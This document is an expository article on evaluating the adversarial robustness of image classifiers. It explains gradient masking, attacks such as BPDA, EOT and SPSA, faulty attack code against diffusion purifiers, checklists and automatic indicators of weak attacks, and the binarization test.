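∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

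In the example, the attack checks whether a value slightly above or below 96 would increase the classifier's loss. If the higher value would, the attack raises the pixel from 120 in steps of 2 until it crosses the edge at 128. Each step is inexact, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

The replacement should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack optimised images for a different model, so it failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

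Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack they built for it, and measured 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. BPDA replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp and lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the model worse, probably because the network had trained against their weaker attack.

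A function's gradient can mislead an attack even if it exists everywhere. Another of the seven papers proposed detecting adversarial examples by their distances to their nearest neighbours in a set of clean images. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector when they made their adversarial images, so they didn't need to repair this gradient. They made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

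A model's own design can give attacks an inaccurate gradient. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes an architecture that makes near-discrete choices on the forward pass but computes its gradient from a soft version that approximates them poorly. A gradient-based attack on such a model can fail without any error message, so the paper adds a gradient-free attack to its evaluation.

### Random defences and averaging

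Some defences alter the image or the network at random each time they classify. A gradient from one run describes that run only, and the next may point elsewhere. The attacker should therefore maximise the average loss over the randomness, a method called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

where E is the average over all transformations and L the loss. The attack draws several transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each, and moves in the direction of their average.

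One of the ICLR defences enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and pads it at a random position to a width of 331, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these combinations and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to the fixed set, and they reduced accuracy to 0% by sampling new combinations. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

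Another defence switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only with single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues first fixed a numerical fault in which the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. They then averaged ten gradients per step, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

### Long computations, and attacks that need no gradient

Purification defences try to move an image back towards ordinary images before classifying it, often by running a network many times in a loop. To compute the gradient, the backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a slope of 0.9 at each step gives a product of about 0.00003, and a slope of 1.1 gives about 14,000. A uniformly small gradient would not hurt PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, but long products can also round to zero or overflow, and a very steep slope may hold only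 over a distance much shorter than the attack's step.

Athalye and colleagues propose solving this problem with reparameterisation, which searches over different variables. Defense-GAN, for example, purifies an input by replacing it with the closest image that a generative network G can produce from a list of numbers z. The attacker can search over z and submit G(z), which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. The gradient then passes through G once and avoids the loop that searches for the closest image. This attack found adversarial examples for every image, but the real purifier is imperfect and changed them enough that they no longer worked. BPDA succeeded against the real purifier 45% of the time, which makes Defense-GAN the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially.

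Uesato and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. They use SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. For n random directions v₁ to vₙ, each a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per pixel value, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · [L(x + δvᵢ) − L(x − δvᵢ)] / 2δ

The attack moves all the pixels at once by a small distance δ, measures how the loss changes, and estimates each pixel's slope by dividing that change by the pixel's signed movement. Suppose two pixels have true slopes of 3 and −1. The direction (1, 1) gives the estimate (2, 2), and (1, −1) gives (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, −1). Because δ is a finite distance, the two loss measurements behind an estimate can also fall on either side of a jump in the loss, which lets the attack detect the change even where the gradient is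 zero.

This method can require many model evaluations. When an image has 3,072 pixel values, the slope estimate for each one contains noise from the other 3,071. If all the slopes have the same size and the loss is nearly linear, 256 directions give the right sign for only about 61% of pixel values, while 8,192 directions give it for about 95%. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps, which took as many as 1.6 million model evaluations per image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

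SPSA is a weak attack when it uses too few directions. On an undefended network for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, accuracy under SPSA was 29% with 256 directions, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used only 16 or 32 directions and concluded from SPSA's weaker results that most of its models had no gradient masking. By the same calculation, 16 directions give the right sign for only about 56% of the pixels in its 28 × 28 images. The comparison is much more informative for the one kernel classifier where the paper found masking.

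### Five defences under better-aimed attacks

Uesato and colleagues tested four defences meant to classify perturbed images correctly. They used 1,000 images for each defence except PixelDefend, for which they used only 100 because of the computation required. They limited perturbations to 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Original type of attack | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
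|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | Transfer of PGD images from the undefended classifier | 15% | SPSA on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Attack on 21 fixed combinations | 36% | Gradient steps on newly sampled combinations | 1% |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | Transfer from the undefended classifier | 75% | PGD through denoiser and classifier | 0% |
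| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Transfer of fast gradient sign images | 75% | SPSA on the whole system | 10% |

PixelDefend purifies an image by making it more likely according to PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to each image. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues found, although the two groups used different versions of the purifier. Each run of PixelDefend takes so much computation that the search was limited, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a longer one might find more adversarial examples.

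The fifth defence uses PixelCNN as a detector. It flags any image whose probability falls below a threshold, set so that it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. It caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from an ordinary PGD attack. Uesato and colleagues then added the image's improbability, weighted by λ, to the quantity PGD minimises. The attack therefore searched for images that were both misclassified and probable, and the detector caught 0% of the resulting examples. These were on average more probable than the original images.

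Only two of the five defences required SPSA. The denoiser had usable gradients, and the earlier attack failed because it optimised images against the classifier alone. Plain PGD also defeated the detector once the attack's objective included it. A large drop in accuracy under a new attack is therefore not enough to diagnose gradient masking, because the old attack may have targeted the wrong system.

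As a control, Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which they did not expect to mask its gradients. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. A model with useful gradients should produce this result, because estimating the gradients from its outputs only adds noise. Uesato and colleagues call the result far from conclusive, since both attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

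### How training can produce masking by accident

In adversarial training, a network can lower its loss by correctly classifying every allowed perturbation of an image, or by changing its loss surface so that the attack returns images that don't fool the network. The way the loss is calculated does not favour robustness.

Gradient masking arises most easily when training uses the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, because one misleading gradient per image is then enough to block the attack. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which single-step training caused masking unless the attack started from a random point. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found single-step training very unstable at a perturbation size of 8/255. Some runs ended in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the single-step attack but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

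Multi-step adversarial training can also produce models that only appear robust, though this is less likely. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimises the cross-entropy on the original image plus β times a penalty that measures how much the model's probabilities change when a ten-step attack perturbs the image. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with this method on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. The two runs below differed only in the random seed.

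| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

An evaluator who relied on PGD would choose the unstable network, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. One part of AutoAttack, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. The other three parts use gradients, and each left the unstable network with about 19% accuracy, so stronger gradient attacks would have corrected only part of the error.

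Li and colleagues called a run unstable when its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 3, seven of ten runs were unstable when training batches had 256 images, all ten were with 128, and none were with 512. At a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable with β = 1, and none were with β = 6. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6.

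These results help reconcile the study with *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), which found no masking in standard models trained with PGD or TRADES. TRADES doesn't always cause masking, and under some settings, whether it does can depend on the random seed alone.

Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty causes the problem, because training can shrink it by fitting the peculiarities of the attack. In an unstable run, the model was briefly more accurate on perturbed training images than on the originals, so the attack was helping it. The penalty's gradient also spiked when the instability began, while the cross-entropy's gradient stayed fairly steady. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes mostly from close study of individual runs.

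Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large training step. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever a measure of the attack's convergence crossed a threshold. When they added this noise in runs with the same seeds that had produced unstable networks, average accuracy was 24.50% under PGD and 19.99% under AutoAttack, almost the same as in regular runs.

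### Diffusion-based purification and incorrect gradients

More recent purification defences use diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise from images. The defence adds random noise to the input, removes it over many steps, and classifies the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10. An attacker therefore has to deal with both randomness and a very long computation.

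BPDA with the identity works badly against diffusion purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) measured 81% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA and 47% under an attack that used gradients through the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the failure to how much diffusion purifiers change even clean images. JPEG compression and simple blurring leave an image nearly unchanged, so the identity approximates them well.

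Computing the full gradient is possible, but easy to get wrong. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, put much of the blame on faulty attack code. Storing every intermediate calculation would take too much memory, so attackers use checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest on the way back. The recomputation has to repeat the original step exactly, and Kassis and colleagues found several ways in which it didn't:

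- **Time.** A common software library and the checkpointing code represented the time of each step in different number formats. Tiny rounding differences accumulated, and in a test on one image with the standard 100 steps, the error was as large as the correct gradient.
- **Guidance.** Some purifiers repeatedly compare the image with the original input to preserve its content. The input then influences the result by a second route, which earlier attacks had left out of the gradient.
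- **Step size.** The code for one attack, DiffHammer, computed images with small denoising steps and then calculated gradients as if the steps had been larger.

They also found that the usual 10 to 20 random samples per gradient left a lot of noise, which kept falling until about 64 samples.

The clearest evidence comes from rerunning two earlier attacks with corrected gradients. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure and GDMP, a guided purifier. An image counts as broken if the classifier gets any of ten purifications wrong at any step of the attack.

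| Purifier | Attack | Earlier gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% |

Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are much larger. Their other comparisons are less clear. When each final image is purified and classified once, their attack left DiffPure with 48.05% accuracy, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study that also aimed to use exact gradients. But Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 samples per gradient, which may explain part of the gain. Two older attacks had already reached 46.88% and 48.28%.

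The guidance error was most serious for MimicDiffusion, which generates its purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The original evaluation left this guidance, the only route from the input to the answer, out of the gradient and reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues included it, which gave the attack a usable gradient. They measured 25.78% robust accuracy when the defence takes a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single wrong answer counts as a successful attack.

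Researchers disagree about whether attacks should average over the randomness. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all purifications gives misleading gradients, and targets only the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues compared this selective attack with plain averaging, using corrected gradients and a majority vote over ten purifications. On DiffPure, robust accuracy was 38.28% under the selective attack and 39.45% under averaging, a difference of three images. On GDMP the selective attack did worse, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.80% under averaging. So far the evidence favours plain averaging, provided the gradients are right.

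The majority vote seems to offer some protection, since DiffPure kept 39% to 48% accuracy under it, depending on the number of votes. Kassis and colleagues reduced this to about 3% with smooth changes spread over many pixels, but they replaced the 8/255 limit with a measure of visual similarity, so the drop is evidence of set error. *TARO* (2026) reports that its own purifier resists this attack much better than standard ones, which fall to 0%. However, *TARO* used 20 random samples per gradient, within the range that Kassis and colleagues found too noisy, so search error could still explain part of the advantage.

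## Checking results and settings for signs of a weak attack

Masked gradients and faulty attack code often leave traces in an evaluation's results. If every search were perfect, some results would always come out in a fixed order. An attack that may change the image more would succeed at least as often as one that may change it less, and an attacker with the model's parameters would do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. When real results break this order, the search is at fault, however robust the model is. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this kind in their study of obfuscated gradients:

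- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

Carlini and colleagues include all five in a much longer checklist. The table shows some of them in results for five CIFAR-10 networks from *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. Each figure is the percentage of images the network still classifies correctly, probably out of only 100 or 200.

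| Network | No attack | FGSM 8/255 | PGD 8/255 | SPSA 8/255 | AutoAttack 8/255 | FGSM 16/255 | PGD 16/255 | PGD, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
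| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 |

FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The last two rows are published defences.

### Raising the limit until every attack succeeds

The first check is to rerun the attack with increasingly large values of ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation set at ε = 0.5 includes the same flat grey picture for every test image. The model gives that picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. At ε = 1 the set contains every possible picture, so an adversarial example exists for every image unless the model gives every picture the same label. If accuracy stays above these levels, the attack isn't working properly.

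*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests attacks on classifiers for paper ballots. One network still classified 16% of the images correctly under an iterative attack with ε = 255/255, which should have left no correct answers. Every iterative attack that used cross-entropy fell short on that type of network, and the paper attributes this to gradient masking.

The curve can look wrong well before that point. When the limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, PGD accuracy fell from 29.5% to 8.0% on the network trained against PGD, but only from 67.5% to 61.5% on Feature Scatter. On the network trained against FGSM, accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5%. A sound search can't produce this rise, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. Both figures are higher than the network's 71.0% accuracy on unaltered images, so the attack would have done better by returning each image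 unchanged.

Passing this check is only weak evidence that an attack is strong enough. Feature Scatter's accuracy fell to 0% under unlimited PGD, yet at a limit of 8/255, AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 28.5 points more than PGD did. Masking can be confined to the area near the original image, and an attack with no limit can move beyond that area.

### Step size, step count, starting point and stopping rule

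Next, the evaluator should check the attack's settings. The number of steps multiplied by the step size gives the furthest that PGD can move a pixel value. One defence, an ensemble of networks trained to differ from each other, was tested using PGD with 10 steps of 0.003 and a limit of 0.031. Starting from the original image, a pixel value could move by at most 0.03, even if its gradient never changed sign, so it could not reach the limit. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0% with 100 steps.

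Steps can also be too large. If each pixel can change by at most 8 and the step is 16, a pixel that starts at 120 can only jump between 112 and 128, so the attack never tries the values in between. Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step if the loss repeatedly falls instead of mostly rising.

Some attacks multiply the step size by the gradient itself instead of its sign. If a gradient entry is 0.0001 and the step size is 0.01, 50 steps move the pixel value by only 0.00005, even if the attack is allowed to change it by up to 0.031. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the original evaluations of two defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

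Carlini and colleagues recommend testing whether an attack uses enough steps by doubling the number and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some models have needed a million. Black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. They also see little reason to stop at 100 steps for the sake of realism, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

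An attack that starts at the original image may fail because the gradient there is zero or points the wrong way. A random start avoids that point, and each restart gives the attack another path. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier research. Steps and restarts are not interchangeable, so the evaluator should increase each separately until the result stops changing.

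A stable result shows only that this particular attack won't find any more adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, an early defence, produces networks whose gradients round to zero, so accuracy under PGD stays at 95% however many steps the attack takes.

An attack's stopping rule can discard successes. PGD may find an image that the model misclassifies and then move on to one that it classifies correctly. If the attack returns only its last image, the result is recorded as a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this behaviour in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Evaluators who used a library to avoid programming errors could therefore still have been affected by this one. Because two evaluations that both report "PGD with 50 steps" can differ for this reason, the library and its version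 are among the settings to check. Their computing budgets may also differ, since one implementation may compute several gradients per step.

Stopping too early causes a different problem in transfer attacks. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, stops just past the boundary between two classes. The designers of a defence based on JPEG compression ran DeepFool on the network without the compression, then submitted the resulting images to the full defence. Compression alters an image slightly, which can push it back across the boundary. The image is more likely to stay misclassified if the attack continues until the model is confidently wrong.

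### Comparing attacks that should differ in strength

With sound settings, the evaluator can compare attacks of different kinds. An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack, and if it doesn't, it probably has a bug or a bad step size. On the network trained against PGD, FGSM left 35.0% accuracy and PGD left 29.5%. On the network trained against FGSM, FGSM left 77.0% and PGD left 0.0%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes such a large gap as a further sign of masking, because it means that the gradient at the original image points in a useless direction. PGD still succeeds in this case, but an evaluator who ran only FGSM would conclude that the network keeps 77.0% accuracy under attack.

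Gradient-free attacks use less information than white-box attacks, so they should do worse on average and rarely succeed on an image where the white-box attack fails. Checking this requires comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same overall success rate may succeed on different images. When the gradient-free attack succeeds where the white-box attack fails, Carlini and colleagues advise looking at those images for something they have in common.

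*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* gives a recent example involving random feature classifiers. These approximate kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. They do so by passing the input through many randomly chosen waves and weighting the results. SPSA did worse than PGD when the classifier approximated a Gaussian kernel, as it should, but much better than the white-box attacks when it approximated a Laplacian kernel. The Laplacian versions draw their wave frequencies from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some waves oscillate extremely fast. The gradient then describes the output only over a tiny distance, while SPSA measures how the output changes over a longer one. One of these Laplacian models also kept its accuracy under white-box attack at very large limits, so the first check would also have raised suspicion.

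A gradient-free attack can suggest that a gradient-based attack is too weak even without outperforming it. On nine other published defences in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, SPSA left accuracy between 2.5 and 12.5 points higher than PGD did. On Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, it left accuracy half a point lower. That difference is too small to be meaningful in such small samples, but it is suspicious that a weak version of SPSA, with only 256 directions per step, did about as well as PGD. The comparison can also miss a problem. On the network with gradient clipping, SPSA did far worse than PGD, as expected, but AutoAttack succeeded on every image and PGD did not.

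Carlini and colleagues note that randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks, because noise in the output hides the small differences that these attacks measure. Rounding or thresholding the confidence scores may remove those differences entirely. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the edge between two classes, needs only the predicted label but takes many more queries.

The crudest comparison for a gradient attack is random search. Carlini and colleagues suggest sampling points far from the original image and, each time one fools the model, sampling only closer points from then on. They recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. If random search fools the model on any image that the gradient attack failed to break, the gradient attack is faulty. A failed random search is very little evidence that the gradient attack works, because random noise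 is a weak attack.

### Inspecting the loss along the attack's path

If these comparisons look wrong, checking how the loss changes with distance from the image can help explain why. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* recorded the loss along a line from each image in the gradient's direction. On an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply near the image and then dropped again, so a large step in that direction was wasted.

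The paper measures this with the cosine similarity between the single-step perturbation and the PGD perturbation, which is 1 when their directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.72 for the network trained against PGD and 0.07 for the one trained against FGSM. It was 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for Feature Scatter, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for the other published defences. But an undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, and PGD breaks that network on every image. A low score is therefore a warning sign only when compared with the score of a network of the same design that is known to be robust.

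*Geometry Is Not Robustness* is more sceptical about such measurements. It trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, one against PGD with a limit of 0.1 and the other with a limit of 0.2. When the study attacked both at a limit of 0.1, their average loss rose along similar paths, to 0.39 and 0.44, and their robust accuracies were also close, at 73% and 75%. At a limit of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%. The loss curves therefore matched the robustness at the limit where the study measured them but failed to predict it at the larger one, which is weaker evidence against such measurements than a mismatch at the same limit would be.

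The study's results on gradient direction support its scepticism better. At the same limit of 0.1, the similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack averaged 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second, which was slightly more robust. Gradients that keep changing direction are a reason to try more steps and restarts, but they don't show that the model's robustness is false.

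### Six automatic indicators

Evaluators have to interpret most of these checks themselves. Pintor and colleagues turned six of them into tests that a program can run on each image, and paired each test with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation ends in an error | BPDA, or a way round the numerical fault |
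| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over the randomness or over nearby points |
| Silent success | The last image doesn't fool the model but an earlier one did | Return the best image on the path |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
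| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack a loss that includes every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before the attack, because a fault there would make the full run pointless. The next three apply to the finished attack. If none of them shows a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unbounded attack.

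Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They repeated each original evaluation and then repaired it.

| Defence | Main repairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Use the logits instead of the softmax | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer | Average over 2,000 nearby points, add steps, return the best image | 67% | 9% |
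| Random input transformations | Average over 200 nearby points, add steps, return the best image | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on how predictions change near the image | 100 steps instead of 50, using the gradient's sign | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | BPDA, and PGD that aims for high confidence | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector with an extra "reject" class | More steps, and a loss that steers away from the reject class | 75% | 3% |

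Silent success alone affected 23% of the images for k-winners-take-all and 33% for the random transformations. Two control networks, an undefended one with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%, triggered no indicators. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two, so even 9% may overstate the defense's robustness.

The drops are large enough to leave no doubt that the original attacks were weak. They are weaker evidence of how well the indicators would work on an unfamiliar defence. Other researchers had already broken every defence except deep neural rejection, so Pintor and colleagues knew that six of the seven had a fault to find, and they set the two numerical thresholds by looking at the same models. Also, when an attack has only ten steps, as with the diverse ensemble, the indicator for incomplete optimisation fires whenever the loss improves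 at all, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

False alarms are harder to assess. Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences with two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Unlimited attacks failed on some images for all six, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tested three of the same defences, and unlimited PGD reduced the accuracy of each to 0%. The two studies may have used different versions of the networks, but it seems more likely that the attacks behaved differently. In that case, the failures come from a problem with APGD at huge limits, and it remains unclear whether the accuracies measured at 8/255 are wrong.

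### A masked defence with none of the five signs

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. An ineffective defence could meet every item, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not meet every item. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, but many researchers still treated the absence of those signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients.

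*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that other researchers published in 2019, adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on ImageNet photographs and attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging several gradients at each step. The table shows one typical pair of networks for each architecture, at a limit of 4/255.

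| Network | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, a transformer, 1,000 classes | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise made the ResNet at least 6 points less robust, although it had seemed to make the network almost 10 points more robust. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks in all, and every one did worse than its noise-free counterpart when attacked with averaged gradients.

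The five signs probably missed this because the noise weakens every attack without stopping any of them. PGD still beats the single-step attack, a larger limit still helps, and the noise hampers gradient-free attacks too. The results stay in the right order, but all the accuracies are too high. Popovic and colleagues relied on the earlier paper's clean result on the five signs and do not report repeating those checks on their own networks, but their conclusion doesn't depend much on this. Carlini and colleagues' longer checklist includes averaging over a defence's randomness, which would have exposed the problem. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this step to the five signs and warn that some masking may still go undetected.

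### Attacks that break their own limit

An evaluator who keeps strengthening an attack can also overestimate the model's vulnerability if the attack changes images more than the threat model allows. Counting those invalid successes can make the measured accuracy under attack lower than the true one.

This happened in a dispute over a defence introduced in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. The defence feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the class predictions from many of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any one layer from dominating. The paper also showed that attacks on the model produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, and presented this as a side effect of robustness.

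In November 2024, a group including Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explained that the attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit within each round, but it measured the change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change from the original was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, within days of learning about it.

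The group then joined other researchers who had been testing the same defence. In their corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) kept to the 8/255 limit and still found the original claim much too high. AutoAttack had left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, but their best attacks left 10.9% and 13.6%.

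Ordinary checks would have cast doubt on the AutoAttack figures. PGD with 500 steps lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 34.6%. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the defence's random choices. They then created adversarial images using a copy of the model that replaced CrossMax with a simple average. These images lowered the original model's accuracy to 22.2%. Averaging gradients over the defence's random choices reduced accuracy to 19.5%, and using more steps, more samples and a margin loss reduced it to 13.8%.

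Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that respect the limit. This doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because Fort used a stronger model than the one in the first re-evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues could train only what the public code allowed. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and comes from one group's attacks. Both are far below 47.9%, so the first re-evaluation's conclusion that the defence was overrated still holds, even though the bug made its figure wrong.

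Fort also questions whether every successful attack within 8/255 should count. When Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people picked the same classes as the model, road for a house and mountain for the sea. If that is common, the perturbation set includes images whose true class has arguably changed, and measured robust accuracy is too low. Two images and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence, though. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in some of their own adversarial examples but not in others.

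Zhang and colleagues now recommend that the attack save its final images to disk, and that a separate script load them, measure their distance from the originals and run them through the unmodified defence. This check would have caught the error immediately, because it compares each image with the original rather than an intermediate version.

The check should apply to the images that the attack submits, not to intermediate ones. One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks deliberately searches within three times the limit for the first 30% of its steps and twice the limit for the next 30%, then returns to the actual limit. This is legitimate and makes promising directions easier to find. But it conflicts with the fix for silent success if the program keeps any image that fools the model, so the program has to discard images outside the limit before it chooses the best one.

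## Testing the attack on a model with planted weaknesses

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack has missed an adversarial example. An evaluator can rule out the first explanation by running the attack on a model that is known to have an adversarial example for every test image. If the attack still fails, its search is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues turned this idea into the binarization test. It works like a unit test, which runs code on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows.

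Checks for suspicious patterns in the results can miss a fault that weakens every attack by a similar amount. The binarization test doesn't rely on such patterns, and it applies equally to attacks that use gradients, model outputs or transfer.

The model with the planted weakness must resemble the defence, because an attack that works on one network may fail on another. PGD could find every planted example in an ordinary network and still fail against a defence that rounds pixel values. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore keep almost all of the defended network, including any part that might block the attack, and replace only its last layer.

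### Building the two-class model

In most image classifiers, many layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer, the readout, turns the features into logits. The evaluator does the following for each test image, with the sample sizes that Zimmermann and colleagues used for most defences:

1. Draw 999 random images inside the perturbation set, changing each pixel value by less than 95% of ε.
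2. Draw one random image at a corner of the set, where every pixel value differs from the original by exactly ε. This is the planted example.
3. Run the original image and all the samples through the defence's feature layers.
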